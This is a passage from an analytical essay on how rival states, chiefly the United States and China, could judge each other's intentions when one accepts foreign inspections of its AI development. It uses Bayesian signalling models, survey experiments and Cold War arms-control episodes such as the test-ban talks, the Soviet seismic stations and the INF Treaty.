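Fearon's case is persuasive about conquest, because the attacker would be risking its own cities on an untried plan. But he accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that matters less to its rival. If that made trust worth only 30 to the hostile state, the chance of exposure needed to deter it would still more than double. The hostile state also acts on its own estimate of what trust will be worth. If it sees a 10% chance that trust will be worth 100, and otherwise values it at 14, the average is 22.6 and the required chance of exposure is 34%.

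### Governments that change

A state can sincerely accept a check and later become hostile, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. New people take office, and current officials may change their minds, perhaps because dominance starts to look achievable. No official has ever held the kind of power that a decisive strategic advantage would bring, so past restraint is a poor guide to how anyone would use it, and rivals may assume the worst.

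Patell and Guest add this to their model by letting a restrained state turn aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage. The rival loses V if an aggressive state exploits it, and c if it starts a preventive war. Even if a signal proves that the sender is restrained today, the rival still expects to lose pV by waiting, so it refrains from war only if

p ≤ c/V.

If being exploited would be ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks when the chance of exploitation is above 10%. Suppose a restrained state has a 3% chance of turning aggressive each year. The total chance is 8.7% over three years and 11.5% over four. A perfect signal of current restraint would be enough to prevent war if the state's advantage were three years away, but not if it were four.

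A receiver that has relaxed its guard after an acceptance may have even less time. In the earlier example, an intrusive check raised the receiver's belief that the sender was cooperative to 0.8, and the receiver needed at least 0.75 to relax. If cooperative states turn hostile at a rate of 3% a year, that belief would drop below 0.75 during the third year without new evidence. Hostile states can also become cooperative, which would slow the decline.

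One remedy is to keep asking governments to accept checks. Patell and Guest think that continuing diplomacy renews reassurances and so provides evidence that the aims of the government giving them have not changed. Repeated inspections could provide stronger evidence, because a government that had turned hostile and started a secret project would have to let the inspectors back in or find an excuse to keep them out. Inspections would be especially useful after a change of leadership.

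Repeated inspections can miss a change in a government's aims if the government does not start anything new. For example, it might misuse a model that it trained openly and within the rules. It can also end the inspections as soon as it no longer needs other countries' trust, so their latest evidence would date from before the shift in power.

Institutions can make it harder for a later leader to change course. Yoder cites Fearon's older argument that public commitments bind the leader who makes them more than they bind successors. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress a stronger role in decisions about first strikes. The wording of such a law would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last,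 more than a week. It might not have covered a strike by AI-enabled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

### Safety motives and peaceful motives

Even if neither power nor aims change, the receiver may misunderstand why the sender accepted. A government may agree to checks on its training runs for a safety motive, because it is afraid of losing control of its own systems. It can easily have that motive without a peaceful one, which is a willingness to leave a rival alone even when it could dominate that rival.

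*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models how self-interest could lead two states to stop racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In some of the situations it describes, both states would rather pause together than race together because they fear a catastrophe, even if neither has any goodwill towards the other. Each still worries that if it pauses, the other will accept the risk and keep racing to win.

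Yoder compares the receiver's problem to an equation with two unknowns: what the sender wants on the issue that matters most to the receiver, and how much the sender cares about that issue compared with others. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany exploited this uncertainty by claiming that its aggression was meant only to reunite ethnic Germans. A government that accepts safety checks out of fear could likewise present its acceptance as proof of peaceful intentions.

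Suppose 40% of governments are cooperative and the rest are hostile, and half of each group fears losing control of AI. If 90% of the fearful governments accept safety checks and 20% of the others do, a government's acceptance raises the probability that it is fearful from 50% to 82%, but the probability that it is cooperative stays at 40%. If instead 70% of cooperative governments and 40% of hostile ones are fearful, acceptance raises the probability that a government is cooperative, but only to 49%.

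Checks meant to keep dangerous technology from terrorists raise the same difficulty. Fearon suggests that the United States and China may share an interest in containing AI-powered biological and chemical engineering, much as Washington and Moscow came to share one in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Despite that shared interest, the American and Soviet governments continued to aim thousands of warheads at each other.

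A safety motive is still valuable to the receiver. If the training runs that frighten the sender could also give it a decisive advantage, fear may restrain it as effectively as goodwill would. But if its researchers then found a reliable way to control such systems, the sender would lose its reason for restraint just as the systems became most useful to it, even though its aims had not changed.

A government might accept foreign checks because it has peaceful aims or only because it fears accidents. A foreign state can try to tell which by proposing a check that does little to prevent accidents, such as having inspectors confirm that a computing cluster is not being used to develop attacks on the foreign state's power grid. A government that worried only about accidents would gain little safety from agreeing, so its consent would be better evidence of peaceful aims.

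A refusal would be harder to interpret, since even a cooperative government has cyber secrets to protect. Yoder's account of the United States and Britain shows how a state can be too pessimistic about another's intentions. In the late 19th century the two countries had several disputes in the Western Hemisphere, over issues that mattered far more to the Americans. As American power grew, these disputes ended in the United States' favour, and their remaining goals turned out to be largely compatible.

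### When partial reassurance is enough

A receiver may not need to be sure of the sender's intentions to hold back from war. Patell and Guest point out that rivals of the United States might doubt whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten other countries' survival. Suppose a rival puts these probabilities at 40%, 50% and 60%. The chance that all three are true is 12%, just above the 10% at which the rival in the earlier example would attack. If the United States accepts foreign checks and this lowers the last probability to 45%, the overall chance falls to 9%. Fairly weak evidence would then be enough to prevent a war. The reassurance might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

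The risks of attacking a nuclear power make governments more patient. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless work. But it says they might take the risk if the rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI. Fearon's technical argument will therefore calm a government only if it believes the argument.

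Yoder also thinks partial reassurance is possible. He cites formal models in which signals sent during a shift in power are informative enough to prevent all-out preventive war between states with compatible goals. Those states may still waste a good deal on conflict short of war. With AI, they might avoid bombing each other's data centres but still race to build more.

The receiver can make signals more credible by maintaining some pressure regardless of what the sender does. *Hedging for Better Bets* (2019) finds that limited containment reduces a hostile state's incentive to feign cooperation. A receiver might keep some of its restrictions on chip exports even after a clean inspection. If this reduced the value of being trusted from 100 to 40 for a hostile state, and from 10 to 8 for a cooperative one, the chance of exposure needed to deter the hostile state would fall from 75% to 52%.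 The cooperative state would still gain 2 by accepting.

Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, likewise find that a rising state can show its preferences by holding back, provided that its rival can respond with limited measures as well as all-out war. But real governments may not use these methods deliberately. *The Uncertainty of Decline* (2013), which examines several historical shifts in power, finds that leaders were largely unaware that their responses could help reveal a rising state's intentions.

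### Taking the option away

A commitment can restrain a hostile state without revealing that it is hostile. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive state keeps a promise, just as a restrained state does, if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain from its advantage. Its rival then does not need to know which kind of state it faces.

Tying one's hands with a public promise is the most familiar way to create such a penalty, but Patell and Guest doubt that it would be enough on its own. With the numbers used above, the penalty to the United States for breaking the promise would have to be at least 80. Hawkish voters would seldom punish the breach. Other countries usually punish a state in later dealings, but a state that dominated them could ignore this. It would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of prospering peacefully, but probably too little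 to make the promise credible.

An escrow deposit puts a state's property at stake instead of its reputation, but if the deposit were repaid on a fixed date, the state could wait for its money and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest placing AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could still use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

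The deposit would have to be enormous, and a sum that looks large today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. A country strong enough to dominate its rivals might also take the chips back by force. But it would have to strike its rivals and the escrow site at once, before anyone could destroy the chips, which is harder than striking its rivals alone.

Foreclosure guarantees go further by making domination very difficult or impossible. A state might build AI systems that can't design decisive weapons, or that always refuse to help with them. A rival that was certain of such a guarantee would be completely reassured on this point, whatever it thought of the state's intentions. But nobody knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. Even a system that never worked on weapons might make scientific discoveries that other people could turn into weapons, or help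 build a successor without the same limits. A method for controlling how every later generation behaves could also lock in bad principles, or make it harder to correct a system that went wrong.

Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if the state launches a first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent, since United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The switch would have to be very hard to fool, or an enemy could disable the data centres by faking evidence of a first strike. Mueller mentions the simpler option of leaving US AI infrastructure open to attack. That would be hard to arrange because private companies own most of the infrastructure and much of it is duplicated. It would also conflict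 with protecting the same sites from sabotage.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to the most drastic of these measures today. They are more hopeful about combining modest ones, because a rival that is uncertain about American power and intentions may need only a little reassurance. That seems right for preventing a war, but a rival deciding whether to stop racing needs much more reassurance. Modest commitments would do little to restrain a state about to gain a decisive advantage.

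Foreign checks would be useful for either purpose, even if accepting them revealed nothing about intent, because someone would have to count the chips in escrow and confirm that the state had no unrestricted systems elsewhere. The two sides would need to agree on the checks before either pulled far ahead, because afterwards the leader would have much less reason to accept limits.

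## How rival governments and publics read the signal

The receiver in the model applies Bayes' theorem without error. It knows how often each type of state accepts checks, and it relaxes once it believes the sender is more than 75% likely to be cooperative. Real officials and voters rarely make such calculations, and they usually have an opinion of the rival before it offers anything. Political scientists have tested how people, mostly students and members of the public, interpret reassurance, and the results are less encouraging than the theory.

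### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's two-round game on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. Software paired the players at random and assigned each a benign or hostile type. The payoffs followed the pattern in Kydd's model, scaled so that the second round paid between nothing and $1. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. Players knew the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. After the first round they guessed their partner's type, for a bonus of $0.50, and said how sure they were.

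Costlier signals were better evidence of benign intent, as the theory predicts. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, but nearly 85% when it was worth twice the second. Players also trusted a partner more after a costlier gesture.

But the players trusted too little overall. Kydd's model predicts that two benign players will always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the experiment's 18 combinations of stakes and trust. They did so at most 54% of the time, when initial trust was high and the stakes were well chosen. With low trust and middling stakes, they failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time.

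This pessimism cost the players money. In one high-trust setting, a benign player could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating in the first round, compared with $0.65 by defecting. Across all settings where cooperating made sense, benign players defected 43% of the time. Defectors also read their partners less accurately. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their trust by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 among players who had cooperated themselves, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%. Playing more games did not noticeably change how people behaved.

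Undervaluing a state's acceptance of foreign checks is a problem for the sender as well as the receiver. In the earlier example, a cooperative state accepts checks only if it expects the receiver to relax at least 60% of the time, so it refuses if it expects this only half the time. Some cooperative states may therefore turn down checks because they correctly expect their rival to give the gesture too little weight.

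The experimenters point out that officials may reason better than students. But a government judging a real rival has a harder task than the players, who had no history with each other, had no voters to answer to, and were told the odds.

### The people who need reassurance most

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was a costly signal from a country that many Americans already disliked. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the deal. People who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds about Iran. Those who already distrusted Iran tended to dismiss the evidence, so the signal pushed opinions further apart.

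Two officials who both follow Bayes' theorem can end up further apart after seeing the same signal if they disagree about what it means. Suppose a dove in the receiver's government puts the chance that the sender is cooperative at 0.6 and a hawk puts it at 0.2. The sender then accepts an intrusive check. If both officials think a cooperative sender is six times as likely to accept the check as an uncooperative one, the dove moves to 0.9 and the hawk to 0.6, and the gap between them narrows from 0.4 to 0.3. If the hawk instead thinks a cooperative sender is only 1.2 times as likely to accept, the hawk moves to 0.23 and the gap widens to 0.67. The dove now wants to relax and the hawk doesn't, so policy depends on which of them has a veto.

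In the laboratory study, even the pessimists became noticeably more trusting after a cooperative move, but in the Iran experiments the sceptics were hard to persuade at all. The most likely reason is that the laboratory partner was anonymous, while decades of hostility shaped how people saw Iran. I expect the Iran result to be the better guide to checks between the United States and China, although it concerns ordinary citizens.

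Governments also judge rivals in groups. Kertzer reports a large experiment on how people assess an adversary's resolve, or willingness to stand firm. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less in response to new information. If judgements of benign intent work the same way, a committee's first impression of a rival could outweigh the rival's later decision to accept foreign checks.

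In one experiment, staff at American foreign policy think tanks and members of the public judged an imaginary rising power by its foreign aid and investment. Behaviour that supported the existing order generally reduced their sense of threat more than friendly statements did. But when the behaviour was already reassuring, friendly statements could reduce it much further. Statements that would be worthless on their own may therefore help foreign governments and publics interpret a country's acceptance of checks, so a government that admits inspectors has reason to explain why.

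### Power, past conduct and broken promises

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested what makes a promise of restraint believable. They asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened to harass American forces if the United States refused, and promised peaceful relations if it agreed. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States was stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

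On a five-point scale, military superiority made China's promise about 0.18 points less believable and its threat about 0.40 points more believable. A record of restraint made the promise about 0.34 points more believable, had no clear effect on the threat, and made people about 13% less willing to resist the demand. The effect of power fits the worry that a state pulling ahead in AI will find it harder to reassure others. But a record of restraint helped about equally whether China was strong or weak, so people may still believe a leading state that has treated earlier inspectors well.

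In the Vietnam story, a China that broke its deal had also behaved more aggressively, so the effect of the broken promise can't be separated from the effect of the aggression. A later experiment, on 1,515 American adults in May 2024, separated the two. Everyone read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up, and half were also told that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. For China, the extra sentence lowered belief in its future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share of people who thought they would probably believe them fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, belief fell by 0.16 points and the share by 5 percentage points, but the fall in the share was too small to rule out chance.

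Americans held a broken promise against a rival more than against an ally. Combined with the Iran result, this suggests that a rival gets less credit for good behaviour and more blame for bad. A government that accepts checks and then ejects the inspectors could therefore end up less trusted than if it had never agreed. It is unclear how much this loss of trust would hurt a state in practice, because people were no less willing for the United States to work with China after learning of the broken commitment.

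Leaders who break a promise to accept foreign checks may also lose support at home, but this is less certain. *Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, found that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. A later attempt to repeat the experiment did not find this effect. A promise to admit a rival's inspectors would also be easy to portray as a mistake from the start.

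A penalty at home can reassure a rival only if the rival knows about it. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* offers some evidence that foreigners notice such penalties. In a survey of 1,404 Americans, respondents expected a hostile country's leader to lose support at home after backing down from a threat, and they expected the loss to be about as large for a dictator as for a democratic leader. This finding may not extend to promises of restraint. Because the respondents were American, it also shows little about how people in Beijing would read an American decision to accept foreign checks.

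### When acceptance looks like weakness or a trick

A receiver convinced of its rival's bad faith can explain any acceptance without changing its mind. It may conclude that the sender gave in because sanctions were hurting it, and that more pressure would win more concessions. Or it may suspect that the sender has moved its secret project elsewhere and wants the receiver to lower its guard. Both explanations imply that hostile states often accept checks, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1 and makes acceptance weaker evidence of benign intent.

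The table shows the effect on a receiver that starts at 0.4 and expects 90% of cooperative states to accept.

| Share of hostile states the receiver expects to accept | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | Belief after acceptance | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 45% | 2 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 85% | 1.06 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

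If hostile states accept checks 85% of the time, the receiver learns almost nothing about the sender's intent from an acceptance, but it may still think it has learned about the sender's strength. Suppose half the hostile states are weak and always accept, and the other half are strong and accept 70% of the time. An acceptance then raises the chance that the sender is hostile and weak from 0.30 to 0.34, but raises the chance that it is cooperative only from 0.40 to 0.41. A receiver that reasons this way will be tempted to demand more after an acceptance.

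The last row assumes that every hostile state would accept checks as a trick. Only a cooperative state would then ever refuse, so the receiver should treat a refusal as proof of good intent. Hardly anyone reasons like that. People who distrust a rival tend to dismiss acceptance as a trick and treat refusal as an admission of hostile intent, but no set of acceptance rates can justify both. If a refusal would lower the receiver's belief that the state is cooperative, an acceptance has to raise it, even if only slightly.

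A government can test whether its view of a rival's intent depends on evidence. Before it proposes a check, its analysts can write down how they would interpret acceptance and refusal. It can also ask them to name a check that a hostile state would refuse. If they can name one, the government should propose it. If they can't, they will learn nothing about intent from any inspection, and they should admit that their view does not depend on the evidence.

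A deeply suspicious receiver can still change its mind. Suppose it starts with a 0.1 probability that the rival is benign and correctly judges the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a benign rival is to send the signal than a hostile one. A strong enough signal will then raise that probability a lot. Suspicion can also be right, as it was about the Soviet biological laboratories. A fixed belief in the rival's bad faith is harmful because the receiver chooses the ratio after seeing what the rival did, so as to keep its conclusion.

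Such beliefs can form quickly. Cebul and colleagues cite the view that Mao Zedong became convinced of America's aggressive aims when its troops crossed the 38th parallel in Korea in October 1950, and dismissed later American promises of restraint. They also describe the problem from the side of the inspected state. Tariq Aziz, a senior minister under Saddam Hussein, complained to United Nations inspectors that Iraq could raise its compliance from 20% to 70% and get nothing in return. Whether or not his figures were accurate, a state that believes this has little reason to comply further.

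In Yoder's account, a state can reassure a rival only if the rival is uncertain about its goals. If the rival is already sure that the two states' goals clash, the state cannot win its trust and does better by appearing tough, in the hope of a more favourable bargain. A cooperative state that thinks its rival is already sure of this may therefore refuse checks and talk aggressively, which confirms the rival's opinion.

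### Starting with reforms at home

When trust is this low, a state might do better to begin with a choice that doesn't depend on its rival. Some political scientists argue that domestic policies can reassure foreigners for this reason, if they meet two conditions. The policies must be related to what the government wants abroad, since otherwise outsiders learn nothing from them. The government must also get most of the benefit whatever its rival does, so that it has reason to act even if it expects no goodwill in return.

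An arms cut does not meet the second condition, because its value depends heavily on whether the rival cuts too, but releasing political prisoners mostly does. The Soviet Union let the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile in 1986, and exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from about 1,000 to 80,000 between 1986 and 1988. The Soviet leadership did not seem worried that the West would exploit such reforms. American officials took them as a sign of change before the two countries signed their missile treaty in December 1987.

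A little algebra shows how independent the choice has to be. Let β be the share of the payoff that is settled at home, and suppose the rival is certain to take advantage. If a cooperative state goes ahead with the reform, it gets 1 on the domestic share and loses 0.9 on the rest. If it does nothing, it loses 0.1 on the domestic share because it wanted the reform, and the rest is worth zero. Reform is better when

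β − 0.9(1 − β) > −0.1β,

which means when β is above 0.45. Above that level, a cooperative state goes ahead however little it trusts its rival. The reform can also be as large as it likes, so the Goldilocks problem of finding a gesture of just the right size disappears. A hostile state would rather keep the old policy, provided that its preferences at home and abroad really do go together.

Even an illiberal policy can reassure a foreign government. After Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in May 1961, American officials worried about his past communist ties and held back. Park suppressed communists and began an authoritarian modernisation programme, largely for his own reasons. By October the American ambassador was reporting that the new government offered much hope, and Park visited the White House before the end of the year. The crackdown reassured American officials because it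 showed that Park shared their goal.

A state might try to reassure a rival by checking its own AI developers. A law requiring them to report accidents to a national regulator would bring most of its benefits at home, and would probably pass the 0.45 test. A cap on the size of training runs would probably fail it, because a country that slows down alone may fall behind its rival.

The link with foreign intentions is the harder condition to meet, because a hostile state also wants reliable AI and obedient developers, and so has good reasons to supervise them. Suppose 80% of cooperative states and 60% of hostile ones would pass the accident law. An observer who initially saw a 40% chance that the state was cooperative should then raise that estimate only to 47%. A law that restrained the government itself would be stronger evidence. For example, a state might let its legislature or courts block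 the use of AI in attacks on foreign infrastructure, and publish their decisions. If 50% of cooperative states and 15% of hostile ones would do this, the observer's estimate should rise from 40% to 69%.

But a government that gives up a way of attacking its rival cares a great deal whether the rival does the same, so the second law is much less independent than the first. I suspect this is a general difficulty with AI. The domestic rules a state can adopt without worrying about its rival are mostly about accidents, and it would hesitate to adopt alone most of the rules that would reveal its intentions towards the rival. The rival must also be able to see that the rules are real, which is easier where courts and newspapers can embarrass the government.

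Even a modest domestic signal could make foreign checks easier to agree on later. In Kydd's model, two states that put each other's chance of being cooperative at 0.1 need a first step worth between 0.20 and 0.25 times as much as the second. If each adopts a domestic reform that triples those odds, each puts the other's chance at 0.25, and the first step can be worth between 0.5 and 1 times as much as the second, a wider range that negotiators would find far easier to hit.

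### Whose intent does a company's consent show?

So far the sender has been a state, but in the United States private companies hold the most capable models. If one of them invited Chinese observers to watch a training run, its shareholders would bear much of the loss from any leaked methods, and its managers might have purely commercial reasons for the invitation, such as impressing customers or encouraging checks that would burden a competitor more.

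A company's consent to foreign checks is evidence about its government's intent only if the chance of consent depends on that intent. Suppose an American company would consent 70% of the time and Washington has no say. Consent is then equally likely under a hostile or a cooperative government, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the receiver learns nothing about Washington. If a hostile government would veto half of those offers and a cooperative one would veto none, the ratio is 2, and the receiver's belief that the government is cooperative rises from 0.40 to 0.57. So a receiver should ask whether officials knew about the offer and could have stopped it. Their silence is the strongest evidence when the company does military work that inspectors might come across, because a government with something to hide there would have had a strong reason to object.

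An order from the government to admit observers is a stronger signal, because the government has made the choice and must defend it against the companies' lawyers and lobbyists. But the government may lose little by giving the order if the losses fall on others. In the original model, accepting means a loss of 6. If companies bear 4 of that and the government bears only 2, a hostile government's gain from accepting becomes 12 − 40d, and the chance of exposure needed to deter it rises from 20% to 30%. A government that compensated the companies would bear their losses itself, which would make its order more credible.

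The order also has to cover the sites where hostile work might be done. A government could open every commercial data centre in the country with little risk if it did that work in its own laboratories or on a contractor's classified machines. An order that covered military and intelligence sites would be a much stronger signal, but a government would be much less likely to issue one.

Patell and Guest give reasons why the line between company and state may matter less than it seems. The American government can buy powerful systems from companies that remain independent, and it may become more closely involved with them. Adversaries may also believe that the ties are close when they aren't. For instance, Chinese military researchers saw an extension of American state power in the achievements of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system beat the best human players at the board game Go. Observers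 who hold this view would credit Washington when a company invited inspectors in, even if the government had nothing to do with it. They would also blame Washington if a company went to court to keep inspectors out, even if the government sincerely wanted to let them in.

Many Chinese developers are private companies too, but they have less room to act against the state's wishes. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a leading developer is very unlikely to admit American inspectors without official approval. Its consent or refusal is therefore better evidence about its government than an American company's would be about the US government.

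The same closeness between state and companies weakens the evidence in other ways. If five Chinese developers accept checks because one ministry told them to, the receiver has seen one decision. If it counts them as five independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, its belief in benign intent rises from 0.40 to 0.96 instead of 0.57. A state with firm control over its companies can also tell them what to show inspectors and which engineers to keep away, which lowers the chance of exposure. An American government that tried this would depend on the silence of employees who can resign and talk to reporters, although secrecy laws would bind those with security clearances.

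Washington and Beijing should therefore look for different things when the other accepts foreign checks. Chinese analysts need to establish whether the American government chose the check or merely tolerated it. American analysts can more easily attribute the choice to the Chinese government, and they more urgently need to find out whether the companies' staff could speak freely to the inspectors.

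## What happened when states accepted arms inspections

Four episodes in arms control show how governments have judged rivals that agreed to inspections. Each account covers what the state agreed to, what it gave up by agreeing, whether a hostile state would have agreed too, what the other government concluded, and whether the state's later conduct proved that conclusion right.

### Three inspections or seven

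In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect explosions in the air or the ocean, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. To verify the ban, inspectors would therefore have to visit the sites of some tremors.

Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year in August 1960, when the United States wanted 20. The Soviet Union withdrew the proposal in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Nikita Khrushchev revived it in December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the United States had already come down to between eight and ten, and that he had hoped for an equivalent move. By February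 1963 the United States was asking for seven.

Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* gave the official argument that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, but said that advances in seismology had made the American demand look unwarranted. In principle, a state could also muffle a blast by setting it off in a large cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, so opponents of a ban assumed the best conditions for cheating and supporters assumed the worst.

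The table compares the rough chance of catching at least one test with three inspections a year and with seven. It assumes that seismologists leave 50 events a year unidentified, that inspectors choose among these at random, and that they always recognise a test when they visit the site.

| Secret tests a year | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 2 | 12% | 26% |
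| 3 | 17% | 37% |
| 4 | 23% | 46% |
| 5 | 28% | 55% |

In the original model, a 20% chance of exposure deters a hostile state. By that standard, three inspections would deter a state that wanted four or more secret tests a year, and seven would deter one that wanted two or more. The numbers are invented, and real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, which would raise the chance of exposure in every case. But they show that an offer of fewer inspections than Washington said it needed could still be informative, because a government planning a regular programme of secret tests would have taken a real risk by making it.

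That is true only if Khrushchev expected to have to honour the offer, and was not counting on the Americans to insist on more inspections. Kennedy's letter suggests that Khrushchev may have expected agreement, because he seemed to believe that the American ambassador Arthur Dean had said two to four inspections would be enough. Dean told Kennedy that he had mentioned only eight to ten. If the misunderstanding was genuine, the offer was better evidence than it seemed in Washington.

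The Americans may also have underestimated how much the Soviet Union stood to lose from inspections, and so given it too little credit for the concession. Khrushchev worried that inspectors would spy on their way to a site. Kennedy agreed to any reasonable precaution during the journey, but admitted he was not sure he fully understood why the matter was so difficult.

The two sides met ten times in January 1963, and the Soviet delegation handed over a list of 73 seismic stations. Moscow then ended the private talks. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on these meetings, officials thought the Soviet government still wanted a test ban and was holding out for better terms. Their conclusion was sensible because it was limited to one specific Soviet goal and did not extend to Moscow's wider intentions.

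In July Khrushchev withdrew the offer and refused any inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where verifying a ban would have required on-site inspections. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the July talks, the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty mainly to isolate China, his rival in the communist movement. Both superpowers went on testing underground and enlarging their arsenals. The Americans were right that Khrushchev wanted some kind of test ban, but his interest in one was a poor guide to how the Soviet Union would behave in the rest of the arms race.

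### The Soviet Union lets inspectors in

Under Mikhail Gorbachev the Soviet government accepted much more. On 28 May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed to place three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. By mid-July American scientists had installed about a dozen instruments near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1986) put the group's first-year costs at $2.4 million. The group expected the permanent stations, with instruments in 300-foot boreholes, to detect explosions at the site as small as a few tons.

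The Soviet Union gave up little by agreeing. It had suspended its nuclear tests in August 1985, so the instruments had none to record, and a hostile government could have accepted them just as easily during a pause. Opening one test site also did not protect the Soviet Union from suspicion about its other site, on Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. On 1 August 1986 the ground shook near Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Smith, in *Geosciences*, explains that regional data could not show whether the Soviet Union had broken its moratorium. Readings from distant stations eventually showed that the disturbance was an earthquake.

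Americans drew different conclusions from the stations. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised the project in public. Several moderate members of the House of Representatives thought it might signal a significant change in Soviet attitudes to verification. NRDC says this led the House to vote on 8 August to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, although Congress later dropped the measure. The Reagan administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada unless they also watched an American test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring device.

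In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk to test how sensitive the stations were. Амрамина and Пилипенко argue in *Советско-американский проект* that the project helped restart stalled official talks, as did the finding that the United States had wrongly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the agreed size limit for nuclear tests. But access did not stop the nuclear tests, the last of which NTI's *Semipalatinsk Test Site* dates to 1989.

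Two official agreements went further. One was the Stockholm Document on military exercises in Europe, which 35 states adopted in September 1986. Any of these states could demand to inspect a suspicious exercise, and its inspectors could enter the area within 36 hours. The host had to accept up to three inspections a year, the same number that Khrushchev had offered. American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk in August 1987.

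The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States to destroy 846. For the first three years, each side could carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year. Each could also station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years.

These checks would have hindered an aggressor more than the seismic stations did. A state that hoped to disguise invasion preparations as an exercise would not want foreign officers to arrive within 36 hours. But the inspections came alongside cuts and withdrawals, so it is hard to isolate the inspections' effect on American opinion.

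| Date | Soviet step | What a state planning to attack Western Europe would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| July 1986 | Seismic stations near Semipalatinsk | Very little |
| September 1986 | Inspections of military exercises | Some chance of surprise |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty | A whole class of missiles, and some secrecy |
| December 1988 | Announcement of large troop cuts | Many of the troops and tanks it would have used |
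| February 1989 | End of the withdrawal from Afghanistan | Little in Europe |
| Late 1989 | No intervention as communist governments fell in Eastern Europe | Its forward positions |

The order of events suggests that Soviet actions in 1989 did more than inspections to persuade the Americans. When President George H. W. Bush took office that January, the Stockholm inspections had been available for two years and INF inspectors had been at work for six months. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, still said publicly that the Cold War was not over, and suspected Gorbachev of trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. The new administration spent months reviewing its policy. Gorbachev had announced his troop cuts by then but had barely begun to carry them out. American doubts faded mostly during 1989, as Soviet troops left and Moscow let its allied governments fall.

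This suggests that giving up forces and territory reassured the Americans more than admitting inspectors did. It doesn't prove this, because an official who changed their mind in December 1989 had also seen the inspections. Inspectors also deserve part of the credit for the reassurance the missile cuts gave, because a promise to destroy 1,846 missiles is weak evidence of good intent until somebody watches it happen.

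### Reassurance or exhaustion

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* treats Gorbachev's policy as reassurance by a leader willing to take risks for cooperation. The rival interpretation is that economic weakness forced him to adopt it. Soviet growth had been slowing for years, the armed forces consumed a large share of national output, and the price of oil, the country's main export, collapsed in 1986. A hostile leader in the same position might also have cut his forces, hoping to rebuild them later.

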